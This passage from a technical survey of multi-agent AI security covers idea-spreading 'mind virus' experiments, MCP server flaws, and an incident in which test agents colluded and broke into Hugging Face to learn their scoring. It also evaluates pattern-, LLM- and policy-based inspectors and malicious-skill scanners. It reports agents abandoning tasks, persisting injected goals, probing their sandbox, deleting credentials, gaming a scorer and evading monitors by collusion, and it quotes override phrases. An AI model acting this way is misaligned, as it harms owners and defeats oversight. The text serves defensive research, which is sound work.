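An agent's warning is therefore poor evidence that the agent itself is safe. At Tarn, Records could send M7 and still have the attacker's request in its memory. A warning that quotes a malicious address also delivers that address to every reader, and some may store it. Because of the 46-hour delay, a defender who watched the agents for a full day after the attack would have seen nothing and might have declared the matter closed. The researchers designed the worlds to expose weaknesses, and the 46-hour figure comes from a single case, so it is no guide to how long such instructions usually stay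 inactive.

### Ideas that spread through saved files

The attacks so far mostly tried to get agents to do something. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents can also adopt a goal and recruit others to it. The researchers were from the AI company Anthropic, its fellows programme and the Lausanne university EPFL. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads agents to pass it on once they adopt it.

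In their first set-up, six agents shared a coding project and a file system. The researchers put the idea in one agent's system prompt, and that agent could only send direct messages. After each agent had taken 30 turns, a separate model read the agents' memory files and scored how far they had adopted the idea. Only a file that clearly advocated the idea counted as an infection. This test is stricter than checking whether an agent once repeated a phrase, but it may miss an agent that acted on the idea without recording it.

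Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The claim that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. In one run with Gemini, agents abandoned their coding work, changed a start-up file so that the idea would persist, and probed the settings of the cloud machine they ran on. This was the only one of 20 trials in which agents probed those settings. Agents talked much more often about converting or "purging" those that had not joined, including in exchanges between agents that had started without the idea.

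The idea's spread depended heavily on how the agents were connected. When the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to persuade the rest, the idea seldom got past the second step. In the fully connected group, most of the spread came directly from the first agent, so the experiment is better evidence about one persistent recruiter than about long chains.

To study long chains, the researchers let agents meet in pairs and erased their conversations after each meeting, so information could survive only in files. The most important file was SOUL.md, copied from the design of OpenClaw, the open-source framework with long-term memory. SOUL.md describes the agent's character and goals. The software inserts it into the system prompt at the start of every session, so an instruction in the file has the same position as the owner's orders.

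If an infected agent infects each new partner with probability p, the researchers expect exponential growth when agents meet more than 1/p others. This is the condition c × p > 1, or R above 1 with no inspector. SOUL.md was the route for 88 per cent of attempts to pass on instructions that demand concrete actions, such as deleting files or running an unknown installation script, according to the Russian security magazine Xakep. The next agent became infected in 55 per cent of those cases. At that rate, two meetings per agent would bring R to 1.1.

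The other 12 per cent of attempts went through ordinary working files. Xakep's figure of about 17 per cent for these files seems more likely to be their success rate than their share of all infections. If it were their share, attempts through ordinary files would have succeeded about 83 per cent of the time, far more often than those through SOUL.md. A success rate of 17 per cent would mean that attempts through SOUL.md, the file with the most authority over an agent, succeeded about three times as often as those through ordinary files.

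In another test, the researchers passed four such instructions through 20 agents in a row and deleted every file except SOUL.md at each step. All four survived, and some infected new agents more effectively at the end than at the start. An instruction can also do harm without a long chain. In one experiment, an instruction led Claude Haiku 4.5 to believe it was on a shared machine where an earlier user had left a mess, and the model deleted a directory that held credentials, access keys and a code project.

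### Content that changes as it travels

Ideas often survived many meetings in a different form. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe a claim about American dominance that turned into a concern for the stability of the Linux software the agents ran on. In a call for AI rights, the argument about rights disappeared, and the call became a moral practice in which each agent chose to treat the next as a real mind and documented that choice. The ideas changed because agents restated them in their own words and mixed them with the helpful character that SOUL.md already described.

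The share of agents infected did not fall as the original idea faded, so a check that looks for the original topic would report that the outbreak had ended while agents were still passing on new instructions. A better check would look for a feature that has to survive for the spread to continue, such as a request to save text in a permanent file and give it to the next agent. Some ideas did not drift because they included instructions to copy them word for word, which makes them easier to recognise.

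### A one-paragraph warning

Adding a one-paragraph warning about mind viruses to the system prompt almost stopped the spread, and it required no new software. Xakep reports that the researchers tried to defeat the warning by revising their instructions over 15 rounds against Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested more than 150 variants, and none infected more than one agent in a chain.

The warning has limits. One infected agent can still delete its owner's files, so a chain that stops after one agent may already have done its damage. The long series of revisions also targeted only one model, which tends to resist openly harmful ideas even without a warning. Most importantly, the warning describes instructions to adopt and spread something. Charlie's questionnaire to Bob on Microsoft's platform had no instruction to spread anything, and M3 at Tarn has none either, so there is little reason to expect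 the warning to stop them.

An agent's other instructions also affected the spread. Agents with an empty SOUL.md were the easiest to infect. Agents passed the infection on less often if they had a queue of coding work or if their prompt told them that they shared a network with other agents.

Choosing a newer model is a less dependable defence. Papadopoulos and colleagues find that the most advanced models tend to be less susceptible, with exceptions. Xakep emphasises the exceptions and describes almost no link between resistance and capability. GPT-5.4 resisted the harmful idea in the coding group but was as vulnerable as Claude Haiku 4.5 in the chain, so a test in one layout is a weak basis for trusting a model in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, found the instruction in its own SOUL.md, deleted it and warned the agent it was talking to.

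### Flaws in the servers that agents use

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, examined servers that organisations had already published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common interface between agents and tools. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists five organisations that fixed a flaw he had reported: Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Mohiuddin says that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had unresolved findings in early October 2026.

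The shared flaw is server-side request forgery. An agent gives the server an address, and the server contacts that address without checking where it leads. Whoever controls the agent's instructions can then use the server as a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, to reach internal systems closed to outsiders.

Google's flaw has a severity rating of 8.0 out of 10. The company fixed it with lists of allowed and blocked addresses and a guard against addresses that change their destination. One of the two content-fetching tools on JPMorgan's server checked each address against an approved list, but the other fetched any address it received. Mohiuddin rates that flaw as medium severity.

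Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no common code or owner would make this mistake independently. One possible reason is that the protocol leaves security to each developer. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) notes that the MCP specification defines no binding security requirements. The document is Mohiuddin's own draft (he is cited here as Syed), not an adopted standard.

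Mohiuddin also demonstrated how a cascade could reach such a server. One agent passes on a malicious instruction as an ordinary work order, as Intake does in M2, and the next agent calls a server that holds credentials or can reach internal systems. Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting". As Antipov (2026) explains in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, the attacker enters through one protocol and uses the trust between components to reach abilities that only another protocol offers. A French account, *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, compares the protocols to rooms with guarded front doors and an unguarded corridor between them.

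*ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* reports that Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers this a form of prompt injection, not a new class of attack. The chain does start with prompt injection, but making the first agent resistant to it would not have fixed Google's server. The new name is still useful if it leads defenders to check the handover between protocols, where the record of who authorised a task often disappears.

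The severity ratings confirm that an attack's last step could do harm in real software, but they do not settle this dispute because they rate the servers, not how readily one agent would pass an attacker's instruction to the next. Google's rating concerns the handling of addresses. A flaw at the security company Rapid7, which scored 2.7 and was fixed in September, allowed someone to insert data into a query.

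### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

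The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after it ended (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*).

Harmful coordination can thus start without an outside attacker and on a channel that nobody inspects. There was no email from a stranger to intercept, as there was with M1 at Tarn. Even a perfectly accurate inspector would have missed every message on the board if it read only the approved channels.

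### From success rates to frequency

In most of these cases, agents did harm by doing things their owners usually want, such as helping a colleague, confirming a claim, tidying a directory or remembering an address. The people responsible seldom noticed in time. The relay game passed through six agents within minutes, while OpenAI needed days to connect its agents with a break-in. Human review can establish what happened, but a defence that has to act during a cascade must be automatic.

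Defenders can't use staged tests to predict how often successful attacks will happen. That number depends on how many people try and how often an attempt works, and researchers measure only the success rate, under conditions they have chosen. Papadopoulos and colleagues also improved their instructions through repeated automated selection, which makes them more likely to succeed than an ordinary attacker's first attempt.

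Moltbook, a social network for agents with tens of thousands of participants at its peak, provides rare evidence of attempts outside the laboratory. According to Xakep, the mind-virus researchers searched its archive and found about 2,000 suspected attempts to spread such instructions, by some 400 authors, but no case of successful spread between agents. If the attempts were independent and the search would have found every success, the true success rate is probably below 0.15 per cent (roughly 3 divided by 2,000, for 95 per cent confidence). But attempts by the same author are likely to resemble one another, and if only 400 attempts were independent, the limit rises to 0.75 per cent.

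Both limits are far below the 55 per cent measured for SOUL.md in the laboratory. Part of the gap may arise because an archive contains only what agents posted. If an agent saved an instruction in a private file and acted on it two days later, the archive would show no sign of it. Attackers may also have little reason to make their instructions spread. The researchers point out that control of one agent often already gives access to its owner's machine and data.

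## Checking requests with rules, language models and written policies

An automatic inspector prevents harm only if it classifies a message correctly before the recipient acts on it. Its position in the system affects whether it can check the message in time. Its accuracy depends on its method, which may be a search for text patterns, an LLM that scores risk, or a written policy that software tests against recorded facts.

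### Where an inspector can sit

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) describes three basic positions for a sentinel agent. A sidecar runs next to one agent and reads what that agent sends and receives. A gateway is a point that all messages must pass through before reaching the recipient. A listener receives a copy of all the traffic without interrupting it.

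A sidecar or gateway can hold a message until the check is complete and block it before delivery. This delays every message, and a gateway can also become a bottleneck or bring down the whole system if it fails. A listener adds no delay and has the broadest view, but it can only raise an alert after a message has arrived. An owner can combine them, for example by using a gateway to block the worst messages and a listener to audit the rest.

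At Tarn, a sidecar next to Records could stop M3 before Records read it, but it would have no record of M1 or M2. A listener would have the whole sequence, but perhaps too late to use it. In a log from Gosmar and Dahl's prototype, three agents are planning a trip, and one tells the others to ignore their instructions and book a non-refundable ticket. The listener's alert came about 10.6 seconds after this message, and the system cut the agent off from the others after 14 seconds. The agent sent two more messages in between. In Wang and Zhang's experiments, GPT-4o-mini typically carried out an injected instruction one step after reading it, so 14 seconds could easily be too long.

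An inspector's position also determines which actions it can check. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, from a call to a remote tool to a background process that keeps running after the agent has moved on. A plain gateway in front of remote tools checks only one of these paths. It would miss the theft in M8, for example, because the script opens its own connection to the outside server. Tarn could stop that transfer by blocking all direct connections, and no one would have to judge it.

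An inspector in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could in principle observe 13 of the 15 paths, but its records contain file names and network addresses, not which tool the agent called or why. Real products may also check fewer paths than they could from their position. When Toyoda and colleagues tested ActPlane, a kernel-level control, on 15 actions, it checked seven. The eight it missed included all seven tool calls.

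They conclude that when one agent delegates work to another, a control covers that work only if the second agent shares the first one's dispatcher (the software that carries out its tool calls) or inherits its security settings. They infer this from the designs, as their tests covered only four of the 15 paths and did not include delegation. This limit matters most in systems that create new workers during a job, because the inspector may not cover those workers when they start.

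### Text patterns

The check that takes the least computation searches for fixed patterns of text. Gosmar and Dahl's prototype has four patterns. The first matches attempts to cancel earlier instructions, the second matches phrases about bypassing safety features or entering a "developer mode", the third matches words such as "password", "token" and "secret", and the fourth matches the names of files that usually hold credentials. The check marks a message if any pattern matches any part of it.

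Matching these patterns is fast, taking 0.035 milliseconds or less for 95 per cent of messages, but it is crude. The third pattern matches the letters "secret" anywhere, so it would flag a harmless note about the company secretary. None of the four patterns would match a request like M3, for customers' names and account numbers, because it contains no suspicious phrase.

### A model that scores risk

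An LLM can assess a request that matches no pattern. The prototype gives the model each message and the conversation so far, and the model returns separate scores between 0 and 1 for prompt injection, data exfiltration (moving protected data to someone who should not have it), hallucination (false or unsupported statements), tool abuse and identity attacks. The prototype flags the message if the prompt injection score is at least 0.70 or any other score is at least 0.50.

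Gosmar and Dahl tested the patterns and the model on 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages, all written by another LLM, Grok 4.7, from guidelines. To make the harmless messages difficult to classify, Gosmar and Dahl included authorised data exports, discussions of security flaws and messages that quote attacks. Two people independently labelled a sample of 100 messages as attacks or harmless. One person's labels matched the intended ones for 98 messages, and the other's for 99.

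The patterns caught 130 attacks (a recall of 0.26) and flagged 50 harmless messages. Gemma 4 12B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, caught 419 attacks (a recall of 0.838) and flagged 57 harmless messages (a false-positive rate of 0.114). The table shows Gemma's results by type of attack.

| Type of attack | Caught by Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 100 of 100 |
| Tool abuse | 47 of 50 |
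| Identity attack | 44 of 50 |
| Prompt injection | 160 of 200 |
| Hallucination | 68 of 100 |

Gemma caught all 180 attacks that Gosmar and Dahl classed as easy, 146 of 185 medium ones and 93 of 135 hard ones. The patterns caught no medium or hard attacks. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the patterns, because the difficulty levels largely depended on whether an attack contained the phrases they match. It may also overstate Gemma's advantage, since attacks written by one LLM may be easier for another LLM to recognise than attacks written by people.

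Gemma's perfect score for data exfiltration is weak evidence that it would catch a leaking response such as M4, which is a plain table sent to a colleague. Gosmar and Dahl do not state whether the 100 exfiltration messages request data, hand it over or include both, and the messages are available only on request. Only hints suggest that many of them ask for data. Gosmar and Dahl describe one of their patterns as covering "requests for sensitive files", and the annotators often disagreed about the line between exfiltration and identity attacks, which would make sense if many of the messages ask for access. Even for the kinds of message in the test, 100 out of 100 is compatible with a true recall of about 97 per cent.

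Gemma was better at detecting an attack than at classifying it. It assigned only 8 of the 50 identity attacks to the right category and labelled most of the others as prompt injection. A system that chose its response by category, for example by revoking a password after an identity attack, would often choose the wrong one.

Inspecting a message took 9.47 seconds on average. If a gateway at Tarn ran the same model on the same laptop, it would add almost a minute in total to the six messages M1 to M6. Gosmar and Dahl conclude that such a model suits a listener but is too slow to check interactive messages before they are delivered. Faster hardware would change this.

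*ORBIT* measured how well a scoring model prevents attacks in a running system. In one test, several agents repaired software in a shared workspace while one of them tried to plant vulnerabilities. A small model, GPT-5 Nano, monitored the agents by scoring every action, which cut the attack's success rate from 72 to 12 per cent. When two agents colluded, the attack succeeded 30 per cent of the time with or without the monitor, because each agent's actions could look harmless on their own.

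A separate inspector can be useful even if it runs the same model as the agent it protects. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on web pages containing prompt injections. Some models recognised an injection when their only task was to look for one, but followed the same injection when carrying out a user's task.

### Adding rules and changing thresholds

Marking a message if either the patterns or Gemma flagged it gave worse results than using Gemma alone. Gemma had already caught all 130 attacks that matched a pattern, so the patterns only added 27 false alarms, which raised the false-positive rate from 0.114 to 0.168.

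Qwen3 8B, the other model in the experiment, caught only 217 of the 500 attacks on its own, with 11 false alarms. Adding the patterns and a check on the sender's behaviour caught 59 more attacks but raised 47 more false alarms. Combining checks in this way helps when one catches attacks that the other misses, but the result always includes the false alarms of both.

Gosmar and Dahl also ran the checks in sequence. The two patterns they considered most precise could flag a message on their own, and the language model checked the rest. With Gemma, this gave the same totals as the model alone and saved 89 model calls, or about 14 minutes. With Qwen3, it produced 12 more false alarms than the model alone, so at least 12 of the 89 messages the patterns flagged were harmless. Gemma's total stayed the same only because Gemma, when used alone, had wrongly flagged those messages too.

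Much of Qwen3's low recall came from the thresholds. A model can score attacks higher than harmless messages but still miss most of them if it gives them 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5. Gosmar and Dahl therefore divided each of a message's five scores by its category's threshold and took the largest result, s. The original rule marks a message when s ≥ 1. They replaced 1 with the value τ that worked best on half of the conversations, then tested it on the other half.

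For Qwen3, the best multiplier was 0.60, which lowers the threshold for prompt injection from 0.70 to 0.42 and the others from 0.50 to 0.30. On the second half of the conversations, Qwen3's recall rose from 0.397 to 0.689 and its false-positive rate from 0.016 to 0.041. Gemma changed much less: its recall rose from 0.850 to 0.895 and its false-positive rate from 0.098 to 0.139. Comparing two models at the same fixed thresholds therefore partly measures how they use the scoring scale.

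Calibration can recover attacks that a model scores as somewhat suspicious, but not ones it scores as harmless. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that some widely used small detectors gave scores near zero to mildly worded injected instructions, even when they appeared in a document where they did not belong. A threshold low enough to catch these would also flag a great deal of ordinary text. M2 and M3 have similarly mild wording.

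### Repeated questions

Some attacks become visible only over several messages, for instance when an agent keeps asking for the same secret. To catch these, the prototype's behavioural check flags bursts of more than eight messages from one sender in ten seconds, messages far longer than the sender's usual ones, and messages that share a distinctive four-word sequence with at least two earlier messages from the same sender.

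In another test with 100 longer conversations, this check caught 40 of the 50 hostile ones. It missed all ten in which the attacker switched between senders, because it keeps a separate history for each sender. The text patterns caught those ten.

The behavioural check also marked all 25 harmless conversations in which someone repeated a question for a good reason, because it compares wording and ignores what the question is about. A colleague who asks three times whether a hotel has confirmed a booking repeats the same words, as does an attacker who asks three times for a password. Gosmar and Dahl suggest passing the check's result to the LLM or to the component that decides on quarantine instead of treating it as a verdict, but they did not test this.

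The check would not help with M3. Orchestrator asks Records for the bank list only once, in a single message of normal length.

### From an intercepted message to a verdict

A written policy can take account of facts that are missing from a message's text. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuadSentinel*, built a guard that turns policies into logical rules and tests both messages and tool calls against them. Before the agents start work, an LLM breaks the policy into statements that can be true or false, called predicates, and rules that combine them. A person can review the result. "Do not publish sensitive information", for example, becomes

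¬(sensitive_info ∧ publish_content)

which means that the two predicates must not both be true. During the run, the guard processes each message in six steps:

1. It intercepts the message before delivery.
2. A component called the state tracker selects the predicates to check. It takes the five whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the message, plus any that the rules for a particular tool require.
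3. An LLM decides whether each selected predicate is true. All the others keep their previous values.
4. The threat watcher, another LLM, raises or lowers the sender's threat level, which runs from 0 (trusted) to 4 (critical).
5. The policy verifier tests the rules against the predicates and lists any violations, with the facts that caused them.
6. A small model, the referee, allows or denies the message, and a larger model reviews denials. If the guard blocks the message, the sender receives the reason and can correct it.

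In one worked example, an agent tells a colleague to disregard its instructions and reveal its system prompt. The state tracker sets the predicate prompt_injection to true, which violates the rule ¬prompt_injection, and the guard blocks the message before it reaches the colleague. A guard that checks only tool calls would let this message through. The logic adds little here, because the LLM makes the whole judgement when it sets the predicate. Rules are more useful when they combine simpler facts. In another example, an agent writes a script that reads the computer's environment variables, which often hold passwords, and prints them to a log. The script breaks the rule only because it does both.

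The referee can also overrule the logic. When a user asks for a summary of information about dark-net markets, the state tracker wrongly sets the predicate for illegal activity to true. The referee allows the search because the agent has a low threat level and reading about a subject is not the same as taking part in it. This avoids a false alarm, but the final decision still rests on an LLM's judgment, not a logical proof. The guard can also miss harms the policy does not mention. In a third case, it allows an agent to create thousands of empty files because no rule covers exhausting a computer's resources.

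Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested the guard on AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful tasks with parallel harmless versions. It caught 85.2 per cent of the harmful tasks and wrongly blocked 2.3 per cent of the harmless ones. Another version, which used Qwen3-235B for every component, caught 88.6 per cent but wrongly blocked 15.9 per cent, so the guard's performance depends heavily on the models it uses. The guard increased running time by about a third. The tests covered whole tasks, many of them harmful requests from the user, so they do not measure how often the guard would catch a harmful message between honest agents.

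The threat level could be misleading at Tarn. Orchestrator is an honest agent with a clean record, so its low threat level would count in favour of M3, which carries the attacker's request. Text written to influence the guard's LLMs can also mislead them, although the guard reduces this risk by giving them untrusted text only as values in fixed fields.

### Who supplies the facts

A rule is only as reliable as the facts it uses, so *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a monitor that does not rely on the LLM for the facts that matter for safety. In its example, an agent responds to computer security incidents and may take destructive steps only with valid approval. Ordinary application code checks the approval, and the monitor never reads the model's notes. The monitor blocked the destructive step when approval was missing and when it was out of date, but each case was run only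 once, so the results demonstrate the design without giving a success rate.

The same approach could distinguish M3 from the identical request on refund day. Tarn could write the rule

¬(account_numbers ∧ ¬refund_ordered)

which forbids a request for account numbers unless the clerk has ordered a refund run. In the middle of the month, M3 makes the first predicate true while refund_ordered is false, so the check fails. On the last day, both are true and the request passes. This works only if refund_ordered comes from the clerk's own orders. If an LLM inferred it from messages, the attacker could make it true by mentioning a refund.

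The rule would still pass M3 if the attacker's email arrived on refund day, because the clerk would have ordered a refund run for other reasons. It would need a second condition linking this particular request to the clerk's order rather than to an email. Checking this requires provenance, which Tarn lost when Intake rewrote the attacker's instruction in M2.

Writing such a policy takes work, and someone has to foresee which data and tasks matter. But a small company with five agents has few legitimate reasons to send out its whole customer list. For the most sensitive data, a few such rules may be more dependable than a general judgement about whether a message looks suspicious.

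### False alarms when attacks are rare

Half the messages in Gosmar and Dahl's test were attacks, and 88 per cent of the messages that Gemma marked were indeed attacks. In ordinary use, harmful messages should be much rarer. Precision, the share of marked messages that are harmful, is

r × q / (r × q + f × (1 − q))

where r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and q the share of all messages that are harmful. Suppose that 1 message in 1,000 is harmful. With Gemma's r of 0.838 and f of 0.114, precision falls to about 0.7 per cent. Out of a million messages, Gemma would catch 838 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly mark about 113,900 harmless ones, or some 136 false alarms for every true one.

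The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08 per cent to give one false alarm per true alarm at the same recall. A test with 500 harmless messages can't confirm such a low rate, because even if it produced no false alarms, it would only show that the rate was probably below 0.6 per cent.

The table applies the same calculation to other checks, assuming that 1 item in 1,000 is harmful whatever the type of item. Chen and colleagues report accuracy instead of recall, so the recall for their three detectors is estimated from the accuracy and false-positive rate. They tested the detectors on web pages, not on messages between agents.

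| Check | What it judged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four text patterns (Gosmar and Dahl) | Messages | 26% | 10.0% | 0.3% | 384 |
| Gemma 4 12B (Gosmar and Dahl) | Messages | 84% | 11.4% | 0.7% | 136 |
| Qwen3 8B, original thresholds (Gosmar and Dahl) | Messages | 43% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 51 |
| Qwen3 8B, calibrated (Gosmar and Dahl) | Half of the messages | 69% | 4.1% | 1.7% | 59 |
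| GPT-6 Astra (Chen and colleagues) | Web pages | about 97% | 14.3% | 0.7% | 148 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Chen and colleagues) | Web pages | about 80% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 50 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard (Chen and colleagues) | Web pages | about 98% | 1.4% | 6.8% | 14 |

The much larger models also produce many false alarms. GPT-6 Astra caught almost every injection but flagged about one clean page in seven. BrowseSafe-Guard did best, although it has only 0.8 billion parameters, about a fifteenth as many as Gemma 4 12B. Chen and colleagues had trained it on pairs of pages that were identical except for the injection. Those pages came from the same collection as the test pages, which gave it an advantage. Its false-positive rate rose to 7.4 per cent when it received the pages in another text format.

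Calibration makes Qwen3's alarms slightly less precise in this setting, though it improves the result on the balanced test. Gosmar and Dahl chose the threshold τ to maximise F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, on data in which about half the messages were attacks. An owner who expects few attacks and has little time to review alarms might prefer a higher threshold.

False alarms also accumulate over a job. If Gemma's errors are independent, it has about a 70 per cent chance (1 − 0.886¹⁰) of flagging at least one message in a harmless ten-message job. The errors are probably not fully independent, because a job about computer security will produce several false alarms and a job about hotel bookings perhaps none. Fewer jobs would then have false alarms, but people who do security work would get most of them.

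The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. In *ORBIT*, the monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28 per cent of harmless tasks, but the agents tried again and completed about as many tasks as before. If each alarm had called a person or quarantined an agent, the harm would have been much greater. But retrying also gives an agent following an attacker's instruction another chance to get its message through.

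Raising the threshold in *ORBIT* removed the false alarms but increased the compromised agent's success rate from 12 to 30 per cent. The rate was 72 per cent in the undefended system, so 30 per cent would still be a large improvement. *ORBIT* describes the change as losing most of the protection, but some owners might accept it in exchange for no false alarms.

Another option is to check flagged messages a second time. In QuadSentinel, a single referee caught every harmful task but wrongly blocked 34.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Adding a review by a larger model cut this to 2.3 per cent, but the system then caught 85.2 per cent of the harmful tasks. The larger model reads only the messages that the first one denies, which also saves time.

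### A warning that quotes an attack

M7, the warning from Records, repeats some of the attacker's phrases, so a text pattern would flag it too. An LLM can in principle consider the surrounding text, but it often flags such warnings as well.

Gosmar and Dahl's corpus includes 50 harmless messages with phrases that the patterns are designed to match, some of them quotations of attacks. As expected, the patterns marked all 50. Gemma's false-positive rate was about six times as high for these messages (23 of 50, or 46 per cent) as for the other harmless messages (34 of 450, or about 8 per cent).

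*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) found a similar pattern in a detector's false alarms on a set of harmless prompts. Technical instructions accounted for 30 per cent of the false alarms, discussions of security or online platforms for 26 per cent, and trigger words with more than one meaning for 20 per cent.

M1 makes a request, while M7 only reports one. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) makes the same distinction when it measures attacks. It does not count an attack as successful if the model quotes, describes, translates or warns about the injected instruction.

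Training can teach a detector some of this difference. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) examines probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. Standard probes wrongly flagged 92 to 98 per cent of harmless texts formatted like injections as attacks. They had learned whatever separated the attacks from the harmless examples in their training data, such as text length and position in the conversation. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data reduced the rate to between 3 and 16 per cent, and the retrained probe still caught a median of 95 per cent of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications not included in the training data, false alarms stayed low, but the share of attacks caught varied with the model and the threshold.

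An inspector's alerts have the same problem as M7. In Gosmar and Dahl's prototype, an alert includes the full text of the flagged message, and the system publishes it where all agents can read it. This keeps the process transparent, but it also delivers the attacker's instruction again, now from a trusted sender. Because the inspector monitors all traffic, it would also flag its own alerts unless it exempted them.

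A general exemption for warnings would be dangerous because an attacker could disguise an instruction as a warning. Records could instead send a warning that identifies the refused request, gives the reason for refusal and includes a reference to a stored copy. This would alert Orchestrator without passing on the attacker's words, and a person could open the original to check the claim.

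## Checking code and other payloads before they run

In M8, the attacker's script reaches Coder described as a "formatting tool", which gives little reason for a check on the wording to flag it. When the script runs, it reads a file of company credentials and sends it to an outside server. A check on code has to discover this behaviour by reading the script or by running it where it can do no damage.

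### Forms of payload

Agents install packages and download files from links, as well as running scripts that arrive in messages. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing sites. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task matches the skill's description. In 86.3 per cent of the malicious skills, the instructions named a fake but trustworthy-looking package for the agent to install first. A check of the skill's own files would not have covered the program that did the damage.

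Some payloads run before the agent starts work. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a skill whose instructions directed users to download a "driver package". The payload ran during installation, before the user gave any command, so a check at the agent's first tool call would have come too late.

Another agent can also write or alter the file. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which malicious instructions led an agent to add code to a harmless skill. Anyone who had already checked the skill would have had no reason to check it again.

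A payload may contain no code. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, studied 157 malicious skills and found 84.2 per cent of the harmful elements in the main instruction file and only 8.5 per cent in executable code. One email skill contained instructions to add the attacker's address as a hidden recipient without asking or telling the user. In other skills, the instructions make the agent prepare a file, which a script in the skill then uses. The instructions and the script can each look harmless alone, so a check needs to cover the whole package.

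### Thirteen harmful behaviours

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) classifies what a malicious tool can do by three traditional aims of computer security: confidentiality (keeping data from people who should not have it), integrity (keeping data and programs correct) and availability (keeping the system usable).

| Aim attacked | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Sending the user's prompts and the agent's activity record to an outside server; saving them in a local file for later theft; sending local files to an outside server; searching for credentials; misusing credentials |
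| Integrity | Inserting false records into the agent's memory or knowledge base; deleting local files; deleting database records; downloading a malicious program |
| Availability | Overloading the main processor; overloading the graphics processor; delaying a tool's response; encrypting files |

The script in M8 combines two of the 13 behaviours, searching for credentials and sending a local file to an outside server.

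### Static analysis

Static analysis means examining code without running it. A simple tool searches for patterns, such as a command that opens a credentials file. A more thorough one traces data from that file to see whether it reaches a network connection. On M8's script, the simple tool could find both the file access and the connection, and the thorough one could link them. Neither could examine a program that a script downloads only when it runs, or determine from the code whether anyone at Tarn ordered the transfer.

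Hu and colleagues tested six detectors. VirusTotal combines the results of many antivirus programs, Bandit and Semgrep search source code for risky patterns, and the other three use an LLM to examine agent tools. The researchers had LLMs write 1,300 malicious tools, 100 for each of 13 behaviours, and inserted the same kind of code into 5,727 real tools. To measure false alarms, they used 1,147 repositories of real tools that they assumed to be harmless. The table shows results averaged over the 13 behaviours and over all the repositories.

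| Detector | Standalone malicious tools caught | Malicious code in real tools caught | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Bandit | 59% | 86% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 1% | 43% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 41% | 37% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 30% | 37% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 15% | 37% | 36% |
| Any of the six | 74% | 92% | 66% |

Flagging a tool whenever any detector raised an alert was 81.4 per cent accurate. Marking everything as malicious would have been more accurate, because 86 per cent of the items were malicious. Bandit flagged harmless repositories more often than standalone malicious tools. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because a repository held about four tools on average, which gave more chances for a false alarm. Hu and colleagues suspect that such false alarms also explain why several detectors did better on malicious code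 inside real tools, since the original code may have triggered the alert.

Cisco's scanner raised few false alarms, but it missed most of the standalone tools that didn't use a network connection. It missed at most 7 per cent of the tools for each of the four behaviours that use a connection, and at least 91 per cent for each of the other nine. It also missed 97 per cent of the tools that only searched for credentials. It would therefore probably flag M8's script because of the script's outside connection.

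Some of the misses are due more to the test than to the detectors, because the test counted as malicious some things that legitimate programs do routinely. One was adding an ordinary row to a table of users, and another was keeping the processor busy for more than five seconds.

### The same scanner on different skills

A scanner's false-positive rate can depend heavily on which collections the tested skills come from. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines public collections into a set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies wrongly flagged 9.4 per cent of harmless skills when the training and test skills came from the same collections, but 62.4 per cent when the test skills came from collections not used in training. It still caught 95.6 per cent of the malicious skills, largely because it tended to flag unfamiliar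 skills.

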